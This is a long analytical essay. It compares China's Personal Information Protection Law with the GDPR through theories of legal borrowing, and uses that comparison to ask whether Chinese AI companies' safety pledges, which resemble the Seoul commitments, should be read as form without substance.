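# China's Personal Information Protection Law and the GDPR as a guide to reading Chinese AI safety commitments

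## The two privacy laws and the AI safety pledges

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's general law on personal data, and the Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL) is China's. The PIPL came five years later and takes much of its structure from the GDPR, including many of its definitions, principles and individual rights. It constrains companies much more tightly than it constrains the Chinese state. In December 2024, a group of Chinese AI companies signed safety commitments that similarly resembled those mostly Western developers had made around a summit in Seoul that May.

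### The privacy laws

The EU adopted the GDPR, formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), on 27 April 2016. It entered into force that May but has applied only since 25 May 2018, according to the European Commission's *Legal framework of EU data protection*. It covers companies and public bodies, while a separate directive covers police and criminal justice authorities and a separate regulation covers the EU's own institutions. Under Article 3, the GDPR applies to anyone who processes data in the course of running an establishment in the EU, and to businesses elsewhere that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. Independent public authorities in the member states investigate complaints and enforce the rules.

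The Standing Committee of China's National People's Congress adopted the PIPL on 20 August 2021, and the law took effect on 1 November. Its territorial reach is similar to the GDPR's. Article 3 covers the handling of personal information inside China, and handling abroad to serve people in China or analyse their activities (*Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China*, translated by Creemers and Webster, 2021). Article 33 applies the law to state organs, subject to special provisions, while Article 72 exempts people who handle information for personal or family affairs. A side-by-side table in Bloomberg Law's *Consumer Data Privacy* shows that neither the PIPL nor the GDPR exempts businesses below a revenue threshold.

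The word "processor" can mislead readers who compare the English texts of the two laws. Most duties under the PIPL fall on the "personal information handler", meaning any organisation or individual that decides for itself why and how to handle the data. The GDPR's term for this role is "controller". The official English version of the PIPL, the National People's Congress' *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021), uses "personal information processor", but in the GDPR a processor is a contractor who works on a controller's behalf.

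*Key amendments to China's Cybersecurity Law*, by the law firm A&O Shearman, treats the PIPL as one of three statutes that form the core of Chinese data regulation. The oldest is the Cybersecurity Law, which dates from November 2016 and covers the duties of network operators, the protection of critical infrastructure and the control of online content. It also requires operators of critical infrastructure to store personal information and other important data inside China. The second, the National People's Congress' *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021), covers all data, personal or not. Its first article lists the "sovereignty, security, and development interests of the state" among its purposes, and the law directs the authorities to grade data by the harm that a leak or misuse would do, with the strictest controls for data that touch national security. The PIPL concerns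 individuals' personal information, and a company that holds customer records will usually have to obey all three laws.

An amendment of October 2025 tied the Cybersecurity Law more closely to the PIPL. Under the new text, translated in Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law*, network operators that handle personal information must follow both laws. The amendment also put artificial intelligence into the Cybersecurity Law for the first time. The new article commits the state to support research, build computing infrastructure, improve ethical norms and strengthen the monitoring of safety risks, but it places no specific duty on the companies that build AI models.

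### The Chinese institutions

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the lead regulator for personal information and for online services generally, and has no close European counterpart. *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022), from Stanford University's DigiChina project, traces the CAC's origins to the Communist Party's propaganda system. The government's central office set up the CAC's predecessor in 2011 to clean up and manage online content. In 2014 the cabinet reorganised that body and gave it its present English name. It also served as the office of a party leading group under Xi Jinping. Since 2018 official documents have described it as "a single institution with two nameplates", one for the state and one for the party, and have placed it directly under the party's Central Committee.

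The CAC enforces the law and also helped write it. NPC Observer's *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* lists the office of the party's Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, which is the CAC under another name, among the principal drafters. *Personal Data, Global Effects* (Lee 2021), an analysis of the first draft, lists the lack of an independent authority among the draft's departures from the European model. The CAC has considerable power over business. In 2022 it fined the ride-hailing company DiDi US$1.2 billion for violating all three data laws, and it withheld the full decision on national security grounds.

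The AI pledges come from a different part of the government. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) is responsible for industrial development and telecommunications. It also helps set technical standards for AI, and in December 2024 it announced a new committee to write them, as Xinhua reported in *China establishes technical committee to further AI standardization* (2024). The ministry oversees a think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), which runs the secretariat of the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), a consortium of companies and research bodies. CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, is also the alliance's secretary-general. An AIIA document is therefore an industry text with at least the tacit backing of MIIT, but MIIT's approval does not amount to enforcement by the CAC.

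The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is a newer network of Chinese research institutions that includes CAICT. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) present it as China's counterpart to the state-backed AI safety institutes of other countries.

### Frontier AI and the voluntary pledges

The usual definition of "frontier AI" comes from the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which defines it as highly capable models or systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the most advanced ones in existence. Because this definition is relative, a model can be at the frontier at release and fall behind a few months later even if its capabilities don't change.

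Such models might help someone mount a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, or might escape the control of the people who run them. Developers have responded to these risks with frontier safety frameworks, which are published policies in which a company says which severe risks it will test for and how. Each framework also sets risk thresholds, or "red lines", which are levels of capability or risk at which the company must add safeguards or stop. The evaluation group METR includes Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework in its list *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

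These frameworks began as initiatives of individual companies. On 21 May 2024, at the second in a series of international AI summits, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to a common, voluntary version, the Seoul commitments. The companies agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set. According to Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, Zhipu.ai was the only Chinese company to sign, although the organisers had approached others before the summit. The regulatory news service MLex (2025) reported that two more Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined in February 2025.

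In December 2024 the AIIA issued a domestic pledge, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (here the AIIA pledge). Seventeen companies were the first to sign, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, DeepSeek and all three Chinese signatories of the Seoul commitments, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI. The English text (China AI Industry Alliance, 2024) contains six commitments, on safety teams and risk management, model testing, data security, infrastructure security, transparency and research. Singer found its wording close to that of the Seoul commitments, and in places identical, and concluded that the Seoul text had probably inspired it directly. The two texts differ most in their treatment of red lines.

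In July 2025 CAICT and several partners presented an expanded version, the *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework*, at a CnAISDA meeting in Shanghai. According to the Chinese security news site Secrss, the additions included international cooperation and the prevention of risks from frontier AI.

Besides the pledges, Chinese developers face a binding regulation. Since 2023 it has required companies to register chatbots and image generators with the government before offering them to the public, and companies had registered 302 such systems by the end of 2024. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* compares the procedure to a licensing regime and notes that its tests concern content, discrimination and other domestic priorities. Catastrophic risk, the main subject of the Seoul commitments, is addressed mainly in the voluntary texts.

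### Chronology

- 27 April 2016: The EU adopts the GDPR.
- 7 November 2016: China adopts the Cybersecurity Law, which takes effect on 1 June 2017.
- May 2018: The GDPR begins to apply. In the same month China brings out its Personal Information Security Specification, a non-binding standard that Lee describes as the main domestic reference on privacy in the years before the PIPL.
- October 2019: Two Chinese scholars, Zhang Xinbao and Ge Xin, put forward an unofficial draft of a privacy law, which DigiChina's *Knowledge Base* (2021) regards as indicative of the policy debate.
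- May 2020: China adopts a Civil Code that includes privacy rights.
- October 2020: The legislature publishes the first official draft of the PIPL. A second follows in April 2021.
- 10 June 2021: China adopts the Data Security Law, which takes effect on 1 September.
- 20 August 2021: China adopts the PIPL, which takes effect on 1 November.
- July 2023: China issues interim measures on generative AI services, the basis of the registration system.
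- 21 May 2024: Sixteen companies agree to the Seoul commitments.
- December 2024: Seventeen Chinese companies sign the AIIA pledge.
- 7 February 2025: The British government adds MiniMax and 01.AI to the list of Seoul signatories.
- 26 July 2025: CAICT and its partners present the expanded Chinese framework.
- 28 October 2025: China amends the Cybersecurity Law and adds the article on AI, with effect from 1 January 2026.
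- 3 December 2026: DeepSeek publishes a policy on systemic risk that names four areas of concern (cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and sorts its unreleased models into three risk tiers, as Yicai Global reported in *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026).

### The question

A common reading of the PIPL is that China adopted the form of European privacy law (its wording, categories and structure) but kept its own substance (whom the rules bind, who enforces them and what they change in practice). Lee gave an early version of this reading when she wrote that the draft sought to protect privacy mainly from private-sector risks and set no clear limits on the state once it invoked national security or the public interest. If this reading is right, should China's AI safety commitments be read the same way?

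If the answer is yes, resemblance to the Seoul text is weak evidence about conduct, and a reader should look instead at what Chinese authorities want from developers and how they get it. The commitments could still matter, since the DiDi fine shows that Chinese data law can have serious consequences for a company. But the PIPL is a statute with fines attached, whereas the AIIA pledge has no penalties and names no enforcer.

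The answer matters to anyone deciding how far to rely on the commitments. Singer hoped that promises by companies in both countries might serve as a stopgap until governments could agree on something permanent. A government that negotiates on that basis, or a foreign developer that slows its own work because it believes Chinese rivals have accepted similar limits, is assuming that companies that make similar promises will behave similarly. A business that builds on a Chinese open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, makes the same assumption in a different way, because the developer can no longer control how people use the model after release. If the assumption is wrong, these parties have taken on a risk they did not account for.

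Readers can also be too suspicious. Singer points out that AIIA working groups led by CAICT officials drew up recommendations and an industry pledge in 2019 and 2020, and that these became the foundation for binding Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Someone who dismissed those texts as public relations would have missed an early sign of regulation. Opinion on the current commitments is unsettled. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* asks whether CnAISDA amounts to a national commitment or is "mostly talk". In *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, a Chinese news report on the DeepSeek policy, Liu (2026) cautions that it remains to be seen whether companies will strictly carry out their self-written safety promises, especially when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

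## What counts as selective borrowing

Selective borrowing means deliberately taking some parts of a foreign rule while changing, omitting or adding others to suit domestic aims. Li and Chen (2024), in *From Brussels effect to gravity assists*, use the phrase for what Chinese lawmakers did with the GDPR. Anyone who applies it has to prove that the drafters worked from the foreign text, directly or through someone who knew it, and that their departures from it serve their own aims.

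### Other reasons why texts look alike

In selective borrowing, a domestic law differs from its foreign source in a consistent way. If the foreign law limits the government in ten places and the domestic law drops or softens eight of those limits, the drafters probably did so deliberately. When drafters instead copy a foreign rule whole, including the parts that don't fit, the differences are few and scattered, such as the name of a ministry or a translation error. A single missing clause is weak evidence of selective borrowing, because drafters also run out of time and misread their sources.

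Similar laws can also arise without borrowing, through independent convergence. The political scientist Colin Bennett asked in 1992 why Western privacy laws had become similar, and Li and Chen list his five explanations: common technical problems, imitation, contacts among experts, harmonisation by international organisations, and pressure from another state. Common technical problems can produce some resemblance even between countries that never look at each other's laws. For example, any legislature that worries about data leaks will probably require companies to keep data secure.

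Two laws may also draw on the same older document. Many of the GDPR's basic principles go back to privacy guidelines that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, issued in 1980, or to the Council of Europe's Convention 108, a data protection treaty of 1981. A country whose law shares only these principles with the GDPR may have taken them from the older texts. Li and Chen trace even the exemption for personal and household use, which the GDPR and the PIPL share, to a Swedish law of 1982.

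Adoption for show is also different, because the government borrows a rule for the impression it makes, without intending to apply it. A possible case comes from Cambodia, which *The Travels and Travails of Chinese Law in Inter-Asia* (Erie and Lin, 2025) discusses. In 2018 the prime minister, Hun Sen, created a council in which members of other parties could advise the government. By 2019 it had thirty members from fifteen parties, but Hun Sen had already disbanded the main opposition party. The council closely resembles the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, and critics dismiss both bodies as ornaments of the ruling party.

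A government can borrow selectively and for show at the same time, by leaving out the troublesome parts of a foreign rule and ignoring the parts it adopts. Detecting this requires checking whether the rule gets a budget and staff after it is adopted, and whether anyone powerful ever loses a case under it, because comparing the texts will not reveal it.

### Form and substance

Some of a rule's substance is visible in its text, so the difference between form and substance is not quite the difference between paper and reality. A reader of a statute can see whether it creates an independent regulator and whether it covers the police, but can learn what the rule changes only from how people and institutions behave.

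Pitman Potter, a Canadian scholar of Chinese law, encountered the gap between form and substance in a dispute over a rule that required leaseholders' consent. In a profile by the Allard School of Law, where he taught, Potter recalls that, to his surprise, a government ministry interpreted this plain requirement to suit its own bureaucratic interest, though nobody was seeking personal gain. He concluded that officials' values had shaped their reading of the text.

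### Theories of how law travels

A legal transplant is a rule or institution that moves from one legal system into another. The legal historian Alan Watson (1993) called them "overwhelmingly common" in *Legal Transplants*, first published in 1974. He rejected the idea that a society's laws usually grow out of its own circumstances. He found that chance, authority and even mistake played a role in Scotland's adoption of Roman law. Teubner (1998) explains in *Legal Irritants* that, on this view, lawyers have to argue from precedent and authority, so they would rather adopt a foreign rule than invent one.

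On Watson's view, Chinese drafters would have chosen the most prestigious model available, and much of what they took would reflect their legal training more than party policy. This has some support, since academic lawyers, mostly specialists in civil law, wrote the early Chinese privacy bills, and Li and Chen think these lawyers' scholarship helped European rules enter Chinese law. It would count against Watson if China had consistently taken the parts that served state interests and rejected the parts that did not. His theory is also weakest where the PIPL is most contentious. His evidence comes largely from private law, such as contract and property, while a privacy law that covers state organs belongs partly to public law. Teubner cites work by William Ewald showing that politics directly reshaped American public law during the Revolution.

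Legrand (1997), in *The Impossibility of ‘Legal Transplants’*, objected that a country can borrow only the wording of a rule. A rule also includes the meaning that lawyers in a particular culture give it, and lawyers in the borrowing country will supply a new one. *Do Legal Theories Travel Freely?*, a more recent essay from Max Planck Law, similarly argues that legal terms can carry quite different assumptions about authority in different places. If Legrand is right, Chinese officials will apply words like "consent" and "necessary" in their own way, and even an exact translation of the GDPR would tell a European little about Chinese practice.

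It would count against Legrand if Chinese courts and regulators repeatedly reasoned about a borrowed clause much as Europeans do. Teubner adds that many institutions have moved quickly and smoothly between Western countries, which is hard to reconcile with Legrand's claim that transplants are impossible. The theory also risks being impossible to refute if every difference in practice counts as proof that meaning did not travel. Legrand and Watson are partly addressing different questions, since Legrand is interested in what a rule means after it arrives and Watson in where it came from.

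Teubner proposed the term "legal irritant" instead. His example is good faith, a principle of continental contract law that an EU directive brought into British consumer law in the 1990s. British judges had earlier called a duty of good faith "inherently repugnant to the adversarial position of the parties", while German courts and professors had spent most of a century building an elaborate system of doctrines on it, including a power to rewrite contracts after great social upheavals. Teubner expected British judges to apply the same words differently, working from the facts of familiar relationships, such as landlord and tenant or doctor and patient. He also expected their own style of reasoning to change in the process. The directive was meant to unify European law, but he predicted that it would create new differences.

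Teubner also explained why some rules are easier to borrow than others. Lawyers can import a rule with moderate adjustments if it has only loose ties to the rest of society, but a rule closely tied to politics or the economy will fail unless politics or the economy changes too. For China, this suggests that definitions and consent procedures would be easy to import, while an independent regulator would meet resistance. It would count against Teubner's account if China had adopted the politically sensitive parts of the GDPR and they worked there as they do in Europe, or if the borrowed rules had left the rest of Chinese law unchanged.

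The theory closest to selective borrowing is selective adaptation, which Potter (2003) developed in *Globalization and Economic Regulation in China* with China's entry into the World Trade Organization (WTO) in mind. In this theory, power relations largely determine how much foreign law a country has to accept and how much local practice it may keep. Within those limits, the outcome depends on perception, complementarity and legitimacy. Perception is how local officials understand the foreign rule and its purpose. Complementarity is the possibility of combining foreign and local norms so that each keeps its essential character. Legitimacy is local support for the result.

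Potter contrasted two ideas of whom regulators answer to. Under "responsible agency", the liberal idea behind WTO rules on transparency, they answer to the people they regulate. Under "patrimonial sovereignty", which he saw in China, they are responsible for society but answer only to their superiors. A privacy law written in that spirit would have the state protect people from companies but give them few means of holding the state to account. If Chinese citizens regularly won privacy cases against government bodies, that would be evidence against the theory. The part about power relations fits the PIPL less well than it fits the WTO. A WTO working party and its predecessor had examined China's trade regime since 1987, and China had to accept rules on publishing its trade laws as a condition of membership. Nobody made a GDPR-style law a condition of anything China wanted as much.

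Market access might still have provided an incentive, through the mechanism that *The Brussels Effect* (Bradford, 2012) describes. *Exporting Standards* (Bradford, 2014), a shorter version of the argument, sets out the conditions under which one jurisdiction can regulate the world unilaterally. It must have a large domestic market, the capacity to regulate and a willingness to enforce strict rules. The target of regulation must be something that cannot easily move elsewhere, such as consumers rather than capital. Finally, companies must find it impractical or too expensive to keep different standards for different markets, a condition called non-divisibility. When these conditions hold, companies follow EU rules everywhere, which is the de facto Brussels Effect. Exporters that have already paid to comply then often lobby their own governments to impose the same rules on domestic competitors.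 If they succeed, the resulting change in foreign law is called the de jure Brussels Effect.

Li and Chen find little sign in China of the expected pattern, in which companies with European customers adopt GDPR standards at home and press Beijing to make them compulsory. They cite 2021 figures showing that the EU had a surplus of only €2.7 million with China in information services trade, against a deficit of €563.6 million with the United States. Google and Facebook, which might have lobbied for common rules, had left the Chinese market. Beijing also could not realistically hope for an adequacy decision, the EU's finding that a country protects data well enough to receive it freely, because EU courts consider how easily the government can access the data. Non-divisibility is doubtful too, because China requires some operators to store data inside the country, which pushes them towards separate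 systems.

This is good evidence against the market mechanism in China, but not against everything Bradford has proposed. Li and Chen report that her 2020 book on the subject also lists the GDPR's prestige as a "gold standard" among the reasons countries copy it. In the same book, she warns that a Brussels Effect on paper in China need not mean that EU principles operate there "in any meaningful way".

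Li and Chen offer their own theory as a complement. In space flight, a gravity assist is a manoeuvre in which a craft passes close to a planet to pick up speed or change course. They argue that China used the GDPR in this way to get past institutional and ideological obstacles on the way to a destination of its own. The theory consists of three hypotheses:

- Several "sources of gravity" pull on a country's privacy law as it develops. In China these included criminal, consumer, civil and cybersecurity law as well as foreign models.
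- A latecomer may align part of its law with a foreign one deliberately, to gain legitimacy and save legislative effort. This is "strategic acceleration".
- The alignment may be temporary. Later the law settles into orbit around other goals, which Li and Chen call "asteroid capture". For China they expect the goal to be cyber sovereignty, the doctrine that a state should control its own digital infrastructure without undue outside influence.

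Some of the hypotheses are harder to test than others. Li and Chen published in 2024, when they already knew the history that the first two describe. Acceleration is especially hard to confirm, because nobody knows how long China would have taken without the GDPR, and scholars were drafting a bill as early as 2005. The third hypothesis is a forecast, and it would fail if Chinese enforcement and later amendments moved steadily closer to European practice. The argument also contains some tension. Li and Chen call the appeal to the EU's prestige "especially weak" for China, but later write that the EU model prevailed mainly because of its "ideational power or regulatory capacity". The most natural reading is that Chinese lawmakers found the GDPR's reputation useful without sharing the beliefs behind it.

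All of these theories except the market version of the Brussels Effect can accommodate a Chinese law that looks like the GDPR, so the resemblance is little help in choosing between them. The parts of the GDPR that the Chinese law omits are more informative. If the omissions follow the state's interests, they favour Potter's theory and Li and Chen's over Watson's. Teubner would also expect politically sensitive rules to fare badly, but because existing institutions resist them, not necessarily because anyone planned it. Telling these two explanations apart requires knowing something about the people who drafted the law.

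### The people who carry rules

Erie and Lin object that the word "transplant" makes law sound like an object that moves by itself, when professors, officials and judges study foreign rules, argue for them and rewrite them. They also object to the usual picture of one sender and one receiver, because governments often compare what several countries offer, a practice Erie and Lin call "law shopping". Cambodia, for example, has taken law from France, Japan, Singapore and Thailand as well as China.

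Erie and Lin's account of Vietnam shows why it matters who carries rules from one country to another. When the Vietnamese government drafted a bill on special economic zones, specialists from Shenzhen University and other Chinese institutions advised it through visits, workshops and training programmes. The bill collapsed in 2018 after street protests against Chinese influence. That same year, Vietnam passed a cybersecurity law that resembles China's in its rules on network operators, critical infrastructure and data storage. Erie and Lin could not identify who brought the Chinese rules into that law, so the main evidence of borrowing is the resemblance itself.

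China has also borrowed from many countries. Zhao and Ng (2017), in *The Law, China and the World*, describe this borrowing over a century of legal reforms, and some of the scholars who urged privacy legislation cited American law alongside European. Uzbek officials, in turn, have studied Chinese data laws for their own legislation, according to Erie and Lin. A clause that began in Europe could therefore reach a third country through China, and comparing that country's law with the GDPR alone would misidentify the immediate source.

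The idea of borrowing can still be useful despite this objection, but the objection changes what a researcher should look for. Particular drafters, rather than "China" as a whole, chose among the GDPR's clauses, and they had other models to consider and superiors to satisfy. A claim that they left something out on purpose is much stronger if there is evidence that they knew about it.

### Testing whether one text depends on another

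The first test is timing, because a text cannot borrow from one that did not yet exist. Drafts count as well as final versions, since a law may circulate for years before adoption. The best evidence of borrowing is a feature that a country's laws lacked before a foreign text introduced it and gained soon afterwards.

Shared wording is stronger evidence of borrowing the more distinctive it is. Li and Chen use both wording and timing to trace the source of the PIPL's reach beyond China's borders. The European Commission's 2012 proposal for the GDPR introduced language about serving people inside a territory from outside it, or monitoring their behaviour. The first official draft of the PIPL, in 2020, used very similar language, and they found nothing like it in earlier Chinese legislation. They conclude that the GDPR was the much more likely source. The shared principles of purpose limitation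 and accuracy are weaker evidence, because the PIPL's drafters could have found them in the OECD guidelines.

Translation complicates this test. An English translator of a Chinese law may choose GDPR vocabulary because English-speaking lawyers know it, and so create a match that isn't in the original. A translation can also hide a match, as with the word "processor" in the official English PIPL. Comparing the ideas and their order in the original languages is safer than counting shared English words.

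Shared oddities are even better evidence of borrowing. An oddity is a feature that serves no purpose where it stands, such as a reference to the wrong article or a term that the drafters define but never use. Two teams working independently are unlikely to make the same mistake, even though they may write the same sensible rule.

A rare clause that appears in two countries' laws can suggest borrowing, even if it isn't a mistake. In 2018 Cambodia amended Article 49 of its constitution to forbid citizens to do anything that would affect the interests of the country. Article 54 of the Chinese constitution forbids citizens to endanger the interests of the motherland. According to Erie and Lin, no other country has such a prohibition. Benjamin Lawrence, who noticed the parallel, thought deliberate borrowing was difficult to prove, but that the close relations between the two governments made it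 more credible.

Contact between drafters, such as joint workshops, study abroad or advisers who worked on both texts, shows that they had the opportunity to borrow. Contact alone is weak evidence that they did. Members of Cambodia's ruling party take part in many Chinese-led exchanges, but so do politicians from countries that have copied no Chinese clause.

Drafters' own statements can be the most direct evidence of borrowing, but they require care. Two leading members of the Cambodian advisory council compared the council to the Chinese body in 2019 interviews. Erie and Lin treat this as evidence of borrowing but not proof, since someone can notice a likeness after the fact. Drafters also have motives to exaggerate or conceal a foreign source. They may cite the GDPR to reassure trading partners, or avoid mentioning it when the official line stresses sovereignty, so an admission is more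 credible when it goes against the speaker's interest.

### A worked example

A likelihood ratio measures the strength of such evidence. It is the probability of finding a shared clause if the later drafters used the earlier text, divided by the probability of finding it if they did not. A ratio of 1 means the clause is no evidence either way.

Suppose two privacy laws, one older and one newer, both require companies to keep personal data secure and to answer a customer's request within 23 days. The figures that follow are also illustrative.

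| Shared clause | Probability if the drafters used the older law | Probability if they did not | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep personal data secure | 95% | 90% | about 1.06 |
| Answer requests within 23 days | 40% | 1% | 40 |

Nearly every privacy law has a security clause, so we would expect one in the newer law whether or not its drafter borrowed from the older one. The 23-day limit is stronger evidence of borrowing. Borrowers change many details, so a drafter working from the older law would keep that number only 40% of the time, but a drafter who had never seen that law would almost always choose something else, such as 15 or 30 days.

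For a reader who starts out thinking borrowing is 50% likely, the security clause raises the probability to about 51%, while the 23-day clause alone would raise it to about 98%. For a sceptic who starts at 10%, the security clause raises it to about 10.5% and the 23-day clause to about 82%. Even several ordinary clauses together are weak evidence. Ten independent clauses, each with a ratio of 1.06, give a combined ratio of only about 1.7. In practice the combined ratio would be lower, because standard clauses tend to appear together.

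On the same figures, the 23-day limit would be missing from the newer law 60% of the time with borrowing and 99% of the time without it, a ratio of about 0.6. If it is missing, the reader who started at 50% should drop to about 38%. An omission is therefore only mild evidence against borrowing, because selective borrowers leave a lot out.

Even a striking match is weaker evidence of direct borrowing if both laws may have drawn on a common source. Suppose that, if the newer law's drafters did not use the older law, there is a 20% chance that both teams worked from the same model law, which contained the 23-day limit. If the newer team would have kept the number 40% of the time in that case too, the probability of a match without direct borrowing rises from 1% to almost 9%. The likelihood ratio falls from 40 to about 4.5, and the reader who began at 50% ends at about 82% instead of 98%.

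## What China's privacy law copied, changed and left out

The PIPL's drafters openly acknowledged using foreign law. Liu Junchen, a deputy head of the legislature's Legislative Affairs Commission, presented the first draft in October 2020, and the NPC Standing Committee's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会公报* (2021), the legislature's official gazette, reprints the speech. Liu said the drafting team had asked experts to collect Chinese and foreign legislation, and that the draft drew on the practice of other countries and international organisations. Liu named the OECD, the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum and the EU, and said more than 140 countries and regions had privacy laws. So if the drafters left out a well-known European rule, they probably knew about it.

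### From consumer protection to a general privacy law

For about two decades from the late 1980s, Chinese civil law protected privacy only as part of a person's reputation. If a newspaper published someone's secrets, that person could win a case only by proving damage to their reputation. According to Li and Chen, a 2009 tort law gave privacy clearer protection of its own. Amendments to the criminal law in 2009 and 2015 made illegally buying or selling personal information a crime if the consequences were severe.

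Consumer law came next. In 2012 the legislature's standing committee adopted a twelve-clause decision on personal information, and it later added similar rules, including an informed consent requirement, to the consumer protection law. Li and Chen, drawing on an article by Emmanuel Pernot-Leplay, see considerable American influence at this stage. The American approach applies separate rules to particular industries and groups of consumers, whereas the GDPR covers most uses of personal data. In practice the Chinese consent rule was weak, because companies could often treat silence as consent or let customers opt out afterwards. Li and Chen add that a consumer law suited a political system that treats the government's own use of data separately.

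China turned towards the European model gradually, but the model had Chinese supporters early on. In 2005 a government office commissioned a privacy bill from a team led by the legal scholar Zhou Hanhua. The bill's principles, legal grounds and individual rights resembled those of the EU's 1995 data protection directive, the GDPR's predecessor, but it set different rules for the public and private sectors. The Cybersecurity Law of 2016 gave people rights to correct and delete their data and required companies to report breaches, and Li and Chen think these provisions imitate the GDPR. They also see the GDPR's influence in a 2017 bill led by the legislator Wu Xiaoling, which went much further on individual rights.

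The Personal Information Security Specification of May 2018 let regulators and companies try out detailed privacy rules before the legislature made such rules compulsory. JD Supra, a legal news site, lists both it and the Cybersecurity Law among the sources of the PIPL's 2020 draft. Liu's speech supports this, since Liu said the drafters had written into law measures that worked under existing laws, regulations and standards. Some European ideas may therefore have reached the PIPL through the Specification rather than directly from the GDPR.

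Lee points out that Chinese practice had previously used *kongzhizhe*, which means "controller", the GDPR's term. The draft law replaced it with *chulizhe*, a word that other Chinese texts had used for a contractor, which is why the official English version uses "processor".

The legislature put the law on its five-year plan on 7 September 2018, according to Conventus Law (2020), and the Legislative Affairs Commission and the CAC began work on it that year. Zhang and Ge's *Personal Information Protection Law (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2019) proposed several new mechanisms, including an expert advisory committee, but Li and Chen report that the law left out many of them.

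The official draft of October 2020 had seventy articles and already contained the rule applying the law beyond China's borders, the 5% fine and the requirement to store some data in China. According to DigiChina's *China's Draft Privacy Law Both Builds On and Complicates Its Data Governance* (2020), the draft largely followed mainstream global approaches. The Chinese law firm Zhong Lun wrote in its *Commentary on the New Draft Personal Information Protection Law* that the draft had absorbed experience from the GDPR and other foreign laws while taking a path that suited China. Legislators revised the draft in April 2021 and twice more in August, in the four days before they adopted it. The gazette explains most of their changes.

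It does not explain why they preferred the European model to the American one. Liu gave reasons for having a single privacy law at all: the existing rules were no longer adequate, the public was complaining about misuse, and data had become important to the economy. Li and Chen's explanation is that the GDPR offered legitimacy and saved effort. This is plausible, but they inferred it from the texts and their history because few records of the internal debate are public.

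### The two laws clause by clause

The GDPR entries in the table follow the 2016 text. They exclude the amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, which the law firm Osborne Clarke marked up in its *General Data Protection Regulation and Digital Omnibus* (2025). The PIPL entries follow the final law in Creemers and Webster's *Translation* (2021).

| | Subject | GDPR | PIPL |
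|---|---|---|---|
| **Copied** | Personal information | Information relating to an identified or identifiable person (Art. 4) | Same test; expressly excludes anonymised information (Art. 4) |
| | Reach abroad | Offering goods or services to people in the EU, or monitoring their behaviour there (Art. 3) | Providing products or services to people in China, or analysing their behaviour; other laws may add cases (Art. 3) |
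| | Access, correction, deletion | Arts. 15–17 | Arts. 45–47 |
| **Changed** | Legal grounds | Six, including legitimate interests (Art. 6) | Seven, without legitimate interests (Art. 13) |
| | Sensitive data | Fixed list; use banned unless an exception applies (Art. 9) | Open list based on likely harm; separate consent (Arts. 28–29) |
| | Moving data to another provider | A right, if the processing is automated and rests on consent or a contract (Art. 20) | A right, if the request meets the CAC's conditions (Art. 45) |
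| | Automated decisions | Right not to be subject to them if the effects are significant, with exceptions (Art. 22) | Right to an explanation and to refuse, if the effects are major (Art. 24) |
| | Impact assessments | When a high risk is likely (Art. 35) | In five listed situations (Art. 55) |
| | Breach notices | To the regulator within 72 hours where feasible; to individuals if the risk is high (Arts. 33–34) | To both "immediately", with an exception for individuals (Art. 57) |
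| | Maximum fine | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Art. 83) | 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover (Art. 66) |
| **Omitted** | Approved destinations | Adequacy decisions (Art. 45) | No equivalent list |
| | Exceptions for particular transfers | Consent, contract and others (Art. 49) | No equivalent list |
| **Added** | Large platforms | No special category | Outside supervision, platform rules, public reports (Art. 58) |
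| | Unfair pricing | No specific rule | Ban on unreasonable price differences set by automated decisions (Art. 24) |
| | Local storage | No general rule | Compulsory for critical infrastructure and large data holders (Art. 40) |
| | Retaliation | No equivalent | Blacklist of foreign organisations; measures against countries (Arts. 42–43) |

China's privacy law broadened the country's legal definition of personal information. 段, 蔡 and 胡, three lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, explain in *《个人信息保护法（草案）》浅析* that earlier statutes defined it as information that could identify someone. The draft also covered information that merely relates to a person the company can already single out. For example, a company that knows only a phone's unique device number can distinguish the phone's user from everyone else without learning the user's name. The lawyers list the definition among the parts that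 drew on the GDPR and other foreign laws, along with the territorial reach, the legal grounds and the size of the fines.

Even so, courts may apply the same words differently. Li and Chen compare a Chinese and an EU ruling on vehicle identification numbers. Both courts concluded that such a number is not, in principle, personal data. The Guangzhou Internet Court stressed that anyone was unlikely to identify a person from the number alone, and that combining it with other sources would be difficult. The EU's Court of Justice used a broader test, based on whether someone is reasonably likely to have the means to link the number to a person.

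#### Legal grounds

For ordinary businesses, the most important omission is "legitimate interests". This GDPR ground lets a company use personal data without consent if the use is necessary for a legitimate purpose, unless the individual's interests or rights outweigh that purpose. The company makes this judgment itself, subject to later challenge. A shop might rely on this ground to search purchase records for fraudulent refunds. Under the PIPL, the shop would need consent or another ground, such as a contract or a statutory duty. Only laws and administrative regulations can add new grounds, so the state decides which further uses are acceptable.

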